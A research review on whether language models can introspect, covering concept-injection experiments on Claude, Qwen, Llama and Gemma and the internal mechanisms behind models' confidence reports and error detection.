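Comparing a model with an outsider is difficult because both read the same text, and the text nearly always contains clues. An experimenter can avoid this problem by running the same prompt with and without a change to the model's activations. If the model reports a change more often when its activations were altered, the text can't explain the difference, because it was identical in both conditions. The report must therefore depend on the model's internal state. The experimenter also knows what a correct report would be, which is rarely the case when a model says it is "90% sure".

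A model can give a correct report without noticing the added activations themselves. The activations might make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. They might also make it mention bread, and it could then read its own words and conclude that something was wrong. Most of the controls in these experiments are meant to rule out one of these possibilities.

### How concept injection works

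Most of this research follows the procedure that Lindsey used on Claude models. For the concept "bread", the steps are:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The remainder is the pattern for bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations. Then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
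3. From just before that question until the end of the reply, add the pattern at the same layer:

   new activations = old activations + strength × pattern

4. Run the same conversation without the pattern and compare the replies.

The pattern's strength has to fall within a fairly narrow range. The model reports noticing nothing if the pattern is weak, and it stops answering the question if the pattern is too strong. For example, with a strong pattern for vegetables, Claude wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

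Lindsey had another model judge the replies. A reply passed only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before naming the concept. The last condition excludes a reply in which Claude denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then remarked that this was odd. In that case, Claude could have found the concept by reading its own words.

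### What Claude models noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed in about 20% of runs at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 untouched runs, which is compatible with an actual rate of up to about 3%. The 20% comes from a search over many layers and strengths, so the models might do slightly worse on new concepts at the same settings.

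To check whether the injected patterns made Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes in general, Lindsey injected them while asking it unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often. He also considered that a pattern for bread, for example, might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and that claiming to detect a thought was the easiest way to bring it up. So he told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept. It still detected the injection in 9 of 50 runs.

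Opus 4.1 was worse at detecting patterns without a clear meaning. It detected random patterns in only 9 of 100 runs, even at four times the strength that worked well for concepts. It also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

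Lindsey stresses that models still fail most of the time and that the mechanism could be shallow and narrow. Claude often adds details that the experiment can't check, such as that a thought feels "artificially placed". The set-up is also unlike anything in training or ordinary use, so it's unclear how far the results apply to normal conversations.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

To pass this test, a model must notice that a concept was injected and name the concept. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald measured the two abilities separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent replies but named the right concept in only 12.9%. Qwen's detection rate reached 53.9%, but its rate of naming the right concept never exceeded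 13.9% at any layer. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but this was checked in only 30 runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and three-quarters of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. When asked only to "name a word", Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, so it may have been falling back on its default noun. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were on average more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected.

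They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. On this account, a correct name comes from the injection's continuing push towards the word. Two further results support this:

- When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the middle or later layers.
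- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct ones took longer, between about 15 and 43 words depending on the layer.

The same study found a serious problem with yes-or-no questions. As with Claude, injections made Qwen only slightly more likely to say yes to plainly false questions. But at many layers, Qwen was as likely to say yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a layer where its reports about itself were clearly more frequent, it agreed in 29% of runs that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. In 16% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such layers, it said yes more often about its own injections than to any of these questions, so agreement with similar questions doesn't explain the whole effect. But a raw detection rate still includes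 a good deal of this agreement, and a control with unrelated questions can miss it.

### Asking where instead of whether

A tester can avoid this bias by asking a question that can't be answered with "yes". In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues showed small open models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers scored the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't reread its own reply and no judge had to interpret it. Their figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words.

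| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right position, when there was an injection | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| "None", when there was no injection | 89% | 63% | 88% |

Guessing among ten positions would be right 10% of the time, so the models had information about where the change was. A general tendency to say yes wouldn't give them that information. But these rates overstate how well the models would locate an arbitrary concept, because Zou and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for accuracy and kept only the 300 concepts that worked best.

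Llama's average includes an extreme case, in which the labels were digits in shuffled order. With these labels, it reported an injection in 87% of untouched runs, yet it still found the right position in 36% of injected runs. A model can therefore have usable information about a change and still usually fail to recognize when nothing has changed.

Zou and colleagues traced the two parts of the answer to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. A group of 32 heads mainly affects whether the model reports a position, and one or two heads in a later layer mainly affect which position it names. The researchers gave the group of 32 the outputs from an injection at one word and the later heads the outputs from an injection at another. The models named the word used for the later heads in 38% to 40% of runs and the word used for the group of 32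 in 3% to 5%.

### Sensitivity and willingness to report

A model that outputs "no" after an injection may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and still output "no". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the source of these denials in Gemma 3 27B.

Researchers injected 500 concepts about 60% of the way through Gemma. Detection rates ranged from 97% of runs for trees to 0% for monuments. Whether Gemma detects an injection therefore depends on the concept, even if a model that detects one often can't identify the concept.

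To analyse the model's components, they used a separately trained approximation of some of its layers, which splits their work into many small "features" that are easier to interpret. They found a circuit with two stages:

1. In the layers just after the injection, large numbers of features respond to the added pattern. Each responds to change in its own direction, and more strongly as the injection gets stronger. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands of candidates, and no small group of them is essential.
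2. In later layers, "gate" features push the model towards answering "no". They are most active when nothing has been added. The evidence carriers suppress them, which lets the model say yes.

Resetting the most important gates to their normal values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the model's answer was forced to begin with "Yes", its success rate at naming the concept fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and identification were again largely separate.

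This circuit also helps address the worry about yes-saying. If injections worked only by pushing the activations along a single "yes" direction, a pattern and its opposite could not both trigger a report. For pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, Macar and colleagues injected the difference between the two concepts' patterns, and then the opposite of that difference. In 23% of pairs, both injections triggered a report.

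#### Changing the threshold

Assistant models learn during training to deny having thoughts or feelings, which could make them deny injections too. Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern that drives refusals in Gemma and repeated the test at a lower injection strength. They also tested the base model.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Injected runs reported | Untouched runs reported |
|---|---|---|
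| Base model | about 40% | 42% |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant with refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model reported an injection equally often whether or not there had been one, so it couldn't detect them. In released checkpoints of another open model, OLMo, the ability was absent after training on example replies and present after the next stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies.

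Removing the refusal pattern made Gemma report far more injections, but it may not have made Gemma better at detecting them. With 63.8% hits and 7.3% false alarms, its sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8. Before the removal, Gemma would have had the same d′ if its true false-alarm rate was 0.12%, which would usually produce no false alarms in a few hundred runs. A looser threshold for reporting could therefore explain the whole increase.

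The largest change came from a learned bias vector, a fixed pattern that Macar and colleagues trained on 400 concepts and then added in every run, whether or not a concept was injected. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming a concept by 54.7 points, with no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate was then 1% or less, sensitivity (d′) was about 3 or higher. Either the vector made the model better at distinguishing runs with an injected concept from runs without one, or the model could already distinguish them very well but rarely reported the injections.

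Macar and colleagues favour the second explanation. The vector improved detection even when they injected the concept at a later layer than the vector, and the layers that mattered stayed much the same. They suggest that the vector mainly makes the model more assertive when there is something to report. But its training rewarded correct reports of injections, so it may also have taught the model to use the evidence better. Either way, a low detection rate alone is a poor measure of what a model registers. Lederman and Mahowald's study of two models also supports this. When a model went on to deny an injection, logit readings from its middle layers showed that "yes" had often become 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" than in runs without an injection, before later layers suppressed it.

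### Can a model tell an injection from a prompt?

The experiments so far ask a model to distinguish an injection from a normal run. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do this by detecting that something is odd, without recognising that the oddity is in its own activations. They therefore added a third kind of run, called "gaslighting", which leaves the activations untouched but uses the prompt to push a concept, for example by telling the model that it is "obsessed with" bread.

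In the two-way version, the model could answer only that the researcher had injected a thought or had done nothing. Like Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B raised few false alarms and detected a fair number of injections, but they also labelled many of the gaslighting runs as injections. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection in any condition.

This mislabelling is weak evidence by itself. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with bread has to choose between "injected thought" and "nothing happened", and neither describes the situation. The three-way version is fairer because it adds the option that the researcher manipulated the prompt. There, all three models failed:

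- Llama 70B performed near chance and chose "injected thought" disproportionately often. With a differently worded prompt, it divided the real injections about equally between "injection" and "prompt manipulation".
- Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.
- Qwen reported some kind of manipulation slightly more often than in untouched runs, but didn't distinguish between the two kinds.

Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the two-way test is compatible with a general sensitivity to irregularity. They accept that the test shows privileged access, since nobody could find the injection in the text, but deny that it shows a process that monitors the model's own states.

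#### The case for the original result

Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models because outsiders have no access to their activations. They tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which are weaker models from 2024. Even among Claude models, only Opus 4 and 4.1 stood out, so failure in weaker models doesn't show that Opus would fail.

The layer of the injection may matter more. The best settings were at layer 2 of 80 for Llama 70B and at layers 8 and 2 of 62 for Gemma, whereas Lindsey's best results came from injecting about two-thirds of the way through Claude. In the first few layers, activations still mostly represent the words of the prompt, so adding the pattern for bread there is rather like adding the word to the text. Nearly the whole model then processes it as if it had been part of the input, so the model may well be unable to tell that kind of injection from a prompt about bread.

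However, Singh and colleagues also searched later layers and chose the settings at which each model was most often correct, so later injections evidently gave their models no advantage. This may be partly because they required each reply to start with a number. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma could detect injections at layer 37, but that a rigid answer format suppressed detection. Gemma's answers that nothing had happened in the three-way test fit this explanation, since a model that gives this answer hasn't mistaken an injection for a prompt.

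Other experiments suggest that at least some models don't treat every oddity as an injection. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with an unrelated word, such as "Bread". Without an injection, neither Qwen nor Llama ever claimed to detect one. But a stray word is a much milder oddity than an instruction to be obsessed with bread. Lindsey injected a concept while Claude read an unrelated sentence, and Claude could both name the concept as a "thought" and copy the sentence correctly. This shows that the injection didn't overwrite the text, but it doesn't test whether Claude could say if an unusual tendency came from the injection or the text.

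Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between anomaly detection and introspection, arguing that detecting an internal change is introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. They also show that a crude detector of large activations can't explain their results, because accuracy was below chance with random patterns of the same size. However, they had picked their concepts for high accuracy, so the comparison is fair only if the random patterns were selected in a similar way.

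This last reply settles less than it seems to, because both sides can accept that the models detect internal anomalies. The remaining factual question is whether a model represents the anomaly as something in its own processing rather than something strange in its input.

#### What would settle it

Anthropic could run the three-way test on Claude, injecting the concept at the layer that worked best in the two-way test. The prompts and injections should affect the model equally strongly, for instance by making it mention bread equally often. Otherwise the model could tell the two conditions apart by strength alone.

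Singh and colleagues suspect that some prompts will always produce nearly the same activations as an injection, in which case no model could distinguish them. A probe would show whether the activations differ enough for the test to be fair. If the probe can separate the two conditions and the model can't, the model lacks access to information in its activations. The model's failure is little evidence against introspection if the probe fails too.

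An easier test would use Gemma 3 27B, which both Singh and colleagues and Macar and colleagues studied. Researchers could run the gaslighting prompts through Gemma and measure the activity of the gate features. If the prompts suppress the gates as much as injections do, the circuit detects oddity in general. If the gates respond only to injections, the circuit detects something more specific, and the failure in the three-way test probably comes from how Gemma turns that signal into an answer.

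A clear pass wouldn't be enough for Singh and colleagues, who also want an intervention that separates a model's reports about itself from the rest of its behaviour. Resetting the gates in Gemma partly meets this requirement, since it reduced detection more than identification. But detection and identification are both reports about the injection, and the experiment doesn't show whether the signal the gates receive is about the model's processing.

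### Alterations that carry no concept

An injected concept has its own meaning, which may make it easier to notice. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered activations without adding a named concept, by zeroing them, scaling them, adding noise or replacing them with other activations. Ferrara then asked the model whether its computation had changed and how sure it was. Each altered run had a matching "sham" run with the same questions but no alteration. The study tested eight open models with 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters.

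The models' answers were no better than guesses. Qwen2.5 7B's answer was "no change" in every run that produced a usable answer. Mistral 7B reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was 0.5007, and Ferrara calculates that any real advantage over guessing must be smaller than 0.0015.

That very tight limit applies to only two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which supplied all 11,216 pairs. The comparison of all eight models used 508 pairs at a single layer, and some models contributed very few because they often failed to answer in the required form. The results for the other six models show no sign of detection but don't rule out a modest effect.

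The alterations did leave traces in the models' activations. A probe at the altered layer distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75% in Mistral, and it made no errors at later layers. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report this kind of alteration. On new examples, the copy identified all 100 altered runs and raised no false alarms in 100 sham runs, so the test could detect correct reports when a model made them.

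#### The signal in the confidence

In two of the eight models, the confidence attached to the answer contained some information about whether the model's state had been altered. Qwen's answer was always that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was 86% in sham runs and 62% in altered ones. Using Qwen's confidence to distinguish the two kinds of run gave an AUROC of 0.65. For GLM-4 9B, the AUROC was 0.57, with a confidence interval that barely excluded chance. Ferrara treats only the Qwen result as established, because these were the two largest effects among eight models and he did not correct for selecting them.

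Even in Qwen, the lower confidence may not be a report about the alteration, because disturbing a model's activations can make it less certain about almost anything. A tester could check this by asking the altered model how sure it is that Paris is the capital of France. If confidence in that answer fell as much as confidence in "no change", the drop would be a side effect of the disturbance. If only confidence in "no change" fell, that would be better evidence that the model had detected the alteration, though the signal would still be too weak to identify individual altered runs reliably.

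#### Why the results differ

The injection studies used different tasks, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict with these. Lindsey also found that Claude had much more trouble noticing random patterns than concepts. Ferrara and Zou and colleagues both tested Llama 3.1 8B. It showed no sign of detecting an alteration in Ferrara's test, where it had only 56 usable pairs, but it located an injected concept 44% of the time in the test by Zou and colleagues. That test used concepts chosen because the model responds to them and asked about position, which brought out an ability that Ferrara's yes-or-no question about an arbitrary change did not. Results from one kind of alteration are therefore a poor guide to results from another.

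### Injected concepts and errors in text

Noticing an injected concept resembles noticing an error in a document in some ways. In both cases, something doesn't fit its context, and the model has to decide whether the mismatch is large enough to mention. Hits and false alarms are the right measures for both, and a strict threshold for reporting can hide good detection in either.

The standard for a useful report is also similar. A good proofreading test gives a model credit only when it quotes the passages that conflict. By that standard, most of the detections that Lederman and Mahowald recorded would get no credit, because the model noticed a problem but misdescribed it, for example by reporting a thought about apples after "volcanoes" was injected. The task of naming the affected word comes closer to locating an error.

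A model can find a wrong total by ordinary arithmetic because the total conflicts with the rows above it, but an injected concept conflicts with nothing in the text and need not make any answer wrong. If an experimenter injected the concept "volcanoes" while a model added up the sales table, the model might detect the concept and still get 675.

The reverse case, an error with no injected pattern, is more common in practice. A model that misreads 340 as 240 and arrives at 575 makes the mistake through its normal processing. The circuit that detects injections in Gemma responds when someone shifts activations away from their usual values, and a confident misreading may not shift them at all. These experiments didn't test whether models that notice more injections also catch more of their own errors. Until someone does, a high score on concept injection is no reason to trust a model's stated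 90% confidence in a sum.

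## What happens inside a model when it judges an answer

When a model makes an ordinary mistake and then writes "that's wrong" or "90% sure", the report has to come from its own processing of the question and the answer, because no experimenter has added a pattern for it to detect. Researchers have found several mechanisms that could produce such reports, from a simple reaction to unlikely words to an evaluation that the model stores once an answer is complete. A model may use several at once, and each misses different errors.

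### Surprise

A statement that clashes with earlier text usually has a low probability, and therefore a high surprisal. A model computes these probabilities anyway, so this warning sign requires no extra computation.

Suppose one company report says that the firm has 12 employees and later that all 40 employees received a bonus. Another report says, truthfully, that the founder is a retired beekeeper. A third says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A model might give the important words these probabilities:

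| Word | Correct? | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40", after the report gave 12 | No | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| "beekeeper" | Yes | 0.0005 | 7.6 |
| "Sydney" | No | 0.15 | 1.9 |

A detector that flags every word with a surprisal above 6.5 catches the contradiction but also flags the beekeeper, and raising the threshold to 7 leaves only the beekeeper flagged. A threshold low enough to catch Sydney would also flag a large share of ordinary words. Surprisal is high for anything unusual, true or false, and low for common misconceptions.

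A tester can partly separate rarity from contradiction by deleting the sentence about 12 employees and measuring surprisal again. If the probability of "40" rises tenfold, the deleted sentence accounts for 2.3 of its 6.9 units of surprisal. The surprisal of "beekeeper" would hardly change.

Models can even give an impossible event a higher probability than an unlikely one, as Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. Under certain conditions, every model they tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance at ranking the two. For example, the models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket "by the brake" than "by the explorer", probably because brakes are more closely related to cars than explorers are.

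People seem to use something besides likelihood for such judgements. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, although they rated both as having almost no chance of happening. Language models' probabilities for descriptions of these events did differ between the two kinds. Surprisal can therefore help identify impossible events, but Michaelov and colleagues found that it does not do so reliably.

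Surprisal is least useful for a model's own answers. In greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable token, so each token has the lowest surprisal available at that point. The size of the chosen answer's lead over the alternatives can still be informative, though. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* measured this lead in four models that handle both images and text. As the tasks got easier, the lead grew for right answers and shrank for wrong ones.

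First-order confidence should produce this pattern. On an easy task, the evidence strongly favours the right answer, so when a model chooses a wrong answer, the margin is usually small. When the models could decline to answer, they withheld low-confidence answers nearly optimally, and the accuracy of the rest rose to almost 100%. First-order confidence can therefore help detect wrong answers chosen by a small margin, but not those chosen by a large one.

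### Matching digits

A model can also check a solution by comparing the numbers in it. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traces how four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters judge solutions to simple word problems. Each solution adds two single-digit numbers and states a conclusion, and the model predicts whether the next word is "valid" or "invalid".

In the lower and middle layers, they found attention heads that respond when the digits of the sum match the digits of the conclusion. They call these consistency heads. The heads can't separate a correct solution from one that repeats the same mistake:

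| Solution | Do the numbers match? | Is everything right? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples | Yes | Yes |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples | No | No |
| 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples | No | No |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples | Yes | No |

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested the models on pairs of solutions, one flawed and one sound. Qwen2.5 1.5B judged both solutions correctly in about 60% of pairs when only one number in the flawed solution was wrong, but in only 12% when both numbers were wrong in the same way. The other three models also did very poorly on these consistent errors. Replacing the output of six consistency heads in Qwen with their output for a mismatched solution changed many of its verdicts.

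All four models predicted the right result every time when given sums such as "5 + 8 =". But a probe could read that result only from the higher layers, while the check took place in the middle ones. Activations pass upwards from layer to layer, so the check couldn't use a result that appeared further up. When the researchers copied activations from Qwen's layer 22 into layer 1, Qwen's accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

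Writing out the working can have the same effect as the intervention. Once a model has written "5 + 8 = 13", the 13 is part of the text and passes through every layer from the first, so the consistency heads can compare it with 16. Similarly, a model that judges the sales table without writing out the sum may only detect that the summary repeats the table's total of 765. If it first writes out the sum and gets 675, it can compare the two totals. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied only small models and very simple sums, so larger models may have better ways to check.

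### Familiar names

With a factual question, the text often contains nothing for the model to compare. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a cue that depends on what the model learned in training. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

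The researchers analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into features people can interpret. Some features in the middle layers were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. An "unknown" feature responded to Wilson Brown, an invented player, and to the song title "Turquoise Submarine", but not to LeBron James or "Yellow Submarine".

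These features affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B declined almost every question, including one about a famous player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, the model made up a fact about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature also weakens the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name.

The features had much less effect on explicit reports. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed its answers only slightly. So a mechanism that controls whether a model answers may contribute little to what it reports about its own knowledge.

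In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead it to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude doesn't recognise the name, so it declines instead of inventing an answer. This mechanism works less well when Claude recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude chose a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the features for familiar names were active, and strongly suppressing them made Claude decline. Koriat described the same weakness in people's judgements about their own memory.

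Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that directly predict wrong answers. The best one in Gemma 2B, an older model, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. This feature also activates on news reports, such as one about a fire whose cause "remains under investigation", so it seems to represent information being unknown to everyone, not just to the model.

### Confidence stored before anyone asks for it

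A model could also judge whether a complete answer fits its question. Two studies by researchers at Google DeepMind suggest that Gemma does this automatically. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (March 2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues asked whether a model computes the confidence it states only on request, or computes it as soon as the answer is complete and retrieves it later.

The order of the text makes it possible to tell whether a model computes anything about its confidence before being asked to rate it. The prompt contains the question, the model's answer, a line break, the instructions for rating confidence and a final colon, after which the model writes its rating. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so those at the line break can't reflect the later request. If they still influence the rating, the model must have computed something about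 its confidence before the request.

Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions without written reasoning. They intervened in five ways:

- Steering: They added a pattern that distinguishes high from low confidence. At the line break, it raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, it worked best in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.
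- Patching: They replaced the answer's tokens with average values, which reduced the rating to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the rating, even though the answer was still scrambled.
- Ablation: They replaced the activations at the line break with an average over high- and low-confidence answers, which partly disrupted the ratings.
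- Swapping: They moved the line break's activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence caused no such shift.
- Attention blocking: They stopped the final colon from reading certain earlier tokens. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Blocking the line break changed about 21%.

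The swaps are the best evidence that the line break stores confidence and not just the answer's content, because each question and answer stayed the same while the rating moved towards the donor's. Attention blocking showed that information moves from the answer to the line break in layers 22 to 28, and from there to the final colon in layers 30 to 36.

The route was visible only with a very short prompt. With the original prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information could also pass through the 100-plus tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues think stored confidence is the main source of the rating in these tests, but not necessarily the only one.

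The line break had the same role in Qwen2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and MMLU questions. Most of the results also held for Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral. But ablating the line break alone had no clear effect in that model, because its written reasoning also carried information about confidence.

#### More than log-probability, but no more accurate

If stated confidence were first-order, it should closely follow the probabilities that produced the answer. Six measures based on log-probability together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering, patching and ablation at the token just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first word, did not change its stated confidence.

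The extra information didn't make stated confidence a better guide to errors than the average log-probability. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the log-probability. The extra variation may come partly from a real evaluation of the answer and partly from the question's topic or the model's habits in using the scale, since a probe can pick up anything in the activations that helps to predict the rating.

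### Catching errors and correcting them

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether the stored signal also helps Gemma catch its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions with greedy decoding and rated its confidence. The researchers then showed the model each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and had the model answer again.

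Gemma approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. At its initial accuracy of 75.5%, about five in six of the answers it flagged were wrong. Its sensitivity (d′) was 1.67, and it was strongly biased towards approving answers. After revision, its accuracy rose to 79.2%.

Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own. Its d′ was 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones. Its own errors are harder to detect because it had already chosen them over the alternatives.

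Among the wrong answers, an answer's log-probability did not predict whether Gemma would flag it (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence did (0.74). A probe on the activations at the line break, which came before the request to check the answer, reached 0.89 or 0.96, depending on the analysis. These activations therefore contain considerable information about Gemma's later verdict that its stated confidence does not.

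Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had endorsed. In both groups, about a third of the changed answers became right. Stated confidence hardly predicted which revisions would succeed (0.52), and combining it with other measures from Gemma's outputs didn't help. The probe reached 0.61, better than chance but too weak to rely on when deciding which revisions to accept.

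The probe did better when the researchers had supplied the wrong answer, scoring between 0.81 and 0.86. They attribute this to a larger and more varied set of changed answers. The task may also be easier because Gemma can replace the supplied answer with the one it would have given itself. The probe would then mainly have to detect whether Gemma can answer correctly on its own.

Interventions on 1,000 questions confirmed that the stored signal can drive error detection. Scrambling the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the activations at the line break raised it to 0.89. The line break is a convenient place for researchers to read the evaluation, but Gemma can detect errors without it, since ablating the line break alone had no effect. The last token of the answer seems to carry the same information, because ablating both tokens in the middle layers impaired detection more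 than ablating the last token alone.

### Is this a second-order process?

Kumaran and colleagues call the evaluation second-order in Fleming and Daw's sense, because a system with only first-order confidence can't detect that its own choice is probably wrong. Gemma rejected about a third of its errors even though it had always chosen the most probable token, and log-probability didn't predict which errors it would reject. The researchers infer that a partly independent signal is responsible.

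They compare this with recall and recognition in people. Someone who can't recall an actor's name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Similarly, a model has to retrieve an answer before it can write one, but it can judge a complete answer by how well it fits the question.

The argument from greedy decoding has a small gap, because the most probable token doesn't always lead to the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is "New" with a probability of 0.40 or "Boston" with 0.35. If "York" then has a probability of 0.5, "New York" has a probability of 0.20, which is less than that of "Boston". A system that compared whole answers could reject "New York" using first-order information alone. This probably doesn't explain much of Gemma's success, though, because the log-probabilities of the wrong answers didn't help to predict which ones it rejected.

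A second reading of the answer might also reveal only that the question was hard. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues estimated how reliably Gemma could retrieve the answer to each question. The stored signal still helped predict which answers Gemma would change and which revisions would succeed. This supports the claim that Gemma evaluates the particular answer as well as the question.

Singh and colleagues' stricter definition requires a representation that means something like "my answer was produced by guessing". The stored signal may instead mean something like "this name doesn't fit this question", which is a judgement about the world. Gemma can make that judgement about anyone's answer, and it did so more successfully with answers the researchers had supplied than with its own.

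In the March results, intervening on the activations that produced the first word of the answer didn't change Gemma's stated confidence. This is evidence against both first-order confidence and a process that monitors how the answer came about, since such a process should have responded to at least some of those changes. Gemma seems to start its evaluation afresh from the question and the finished answer.

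The signal meets part of Singh and colleagues' standard, since later stages of the model use it to set confidence and judge errors. It is therefore reasonable to call it second-order in Fleming and Daw's sense, but neither study shows that it represents the model's own processing. The studies also don't establish privileged access, because neither compared Gemma's judgements with those of another model that had read the same questions and answers. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection "in a stronger sense".

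### What a correctness probe detects

A probe trained to predict whether a model's answers are right could have learned to detect the model's own judgement of them rather than a signal of the truth. Models usually judge their right answers to be right and at least some of their wrong answers to be wrong, so a probe could predict correctness from that judgement.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on cases where correctness and the model's judgement conflict. Lu asked four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters questions about mathematics and film actors, and sampled eight answers per question from each model. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each, asked the model whether each answer was correct, and kept only the pairs where the model was confident in both verdicts.

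| | Model judges it right | Model judges it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Agreement | Conflict |
| Wrong answer | Conflict | Agreement |

For example, if a model answers 197 to 14 × 14 and then confirms that answer, the case belongs in the lower left cell. A probe that detects correctness should score right answers that the model rejected higher than wrong answers that it endorsed, while a probe that detects the model's judgement should do the reverse.

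Lu built a simple probe by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for right answers, without using the model's verdicts. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the model was asked for a verdict. Lu then tested the mathematics probe on film questions and the film probe on mathematics questions. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model had endorsed above right answers that it had rejected. The AUROC for this ordering was between 0.57 and 0.87, whereas a probe for correctness would have scored below 0.5.

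The contrast was clearer when Lu separated the model's judgement of an answer from the answer's correctness. In every test, a direction fitted to the model's judgement carried over between subjects (AUROC 0.57 to 0.93), while a direction fitted to correctness did worse than chance at identifying right answers (AUROC 0.17 to 0.44). The difference remained after Lu adjusted for the length and log-probability of the answers.

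Lu selected cases in which the model had confidently misjudged its answer, which helps explain the scores below chance. In these cases, the evidence the model used was misleading, so a probe that picks up the same evidence will do badly on them even if it works well on ordinary answers. The results also cover only linear directions, so a more complex probe might find a separate signal of correctness. Lu adds that the model's judgement may reflect commitment to an answer instead of a check on whether the answer is right.

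That possibility fits the results of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In Gemma 4, activations after the answer predicted whether the model would later stand by it (AUROC 0.94) better than they predicted whether it was right (AUROC 0.66).

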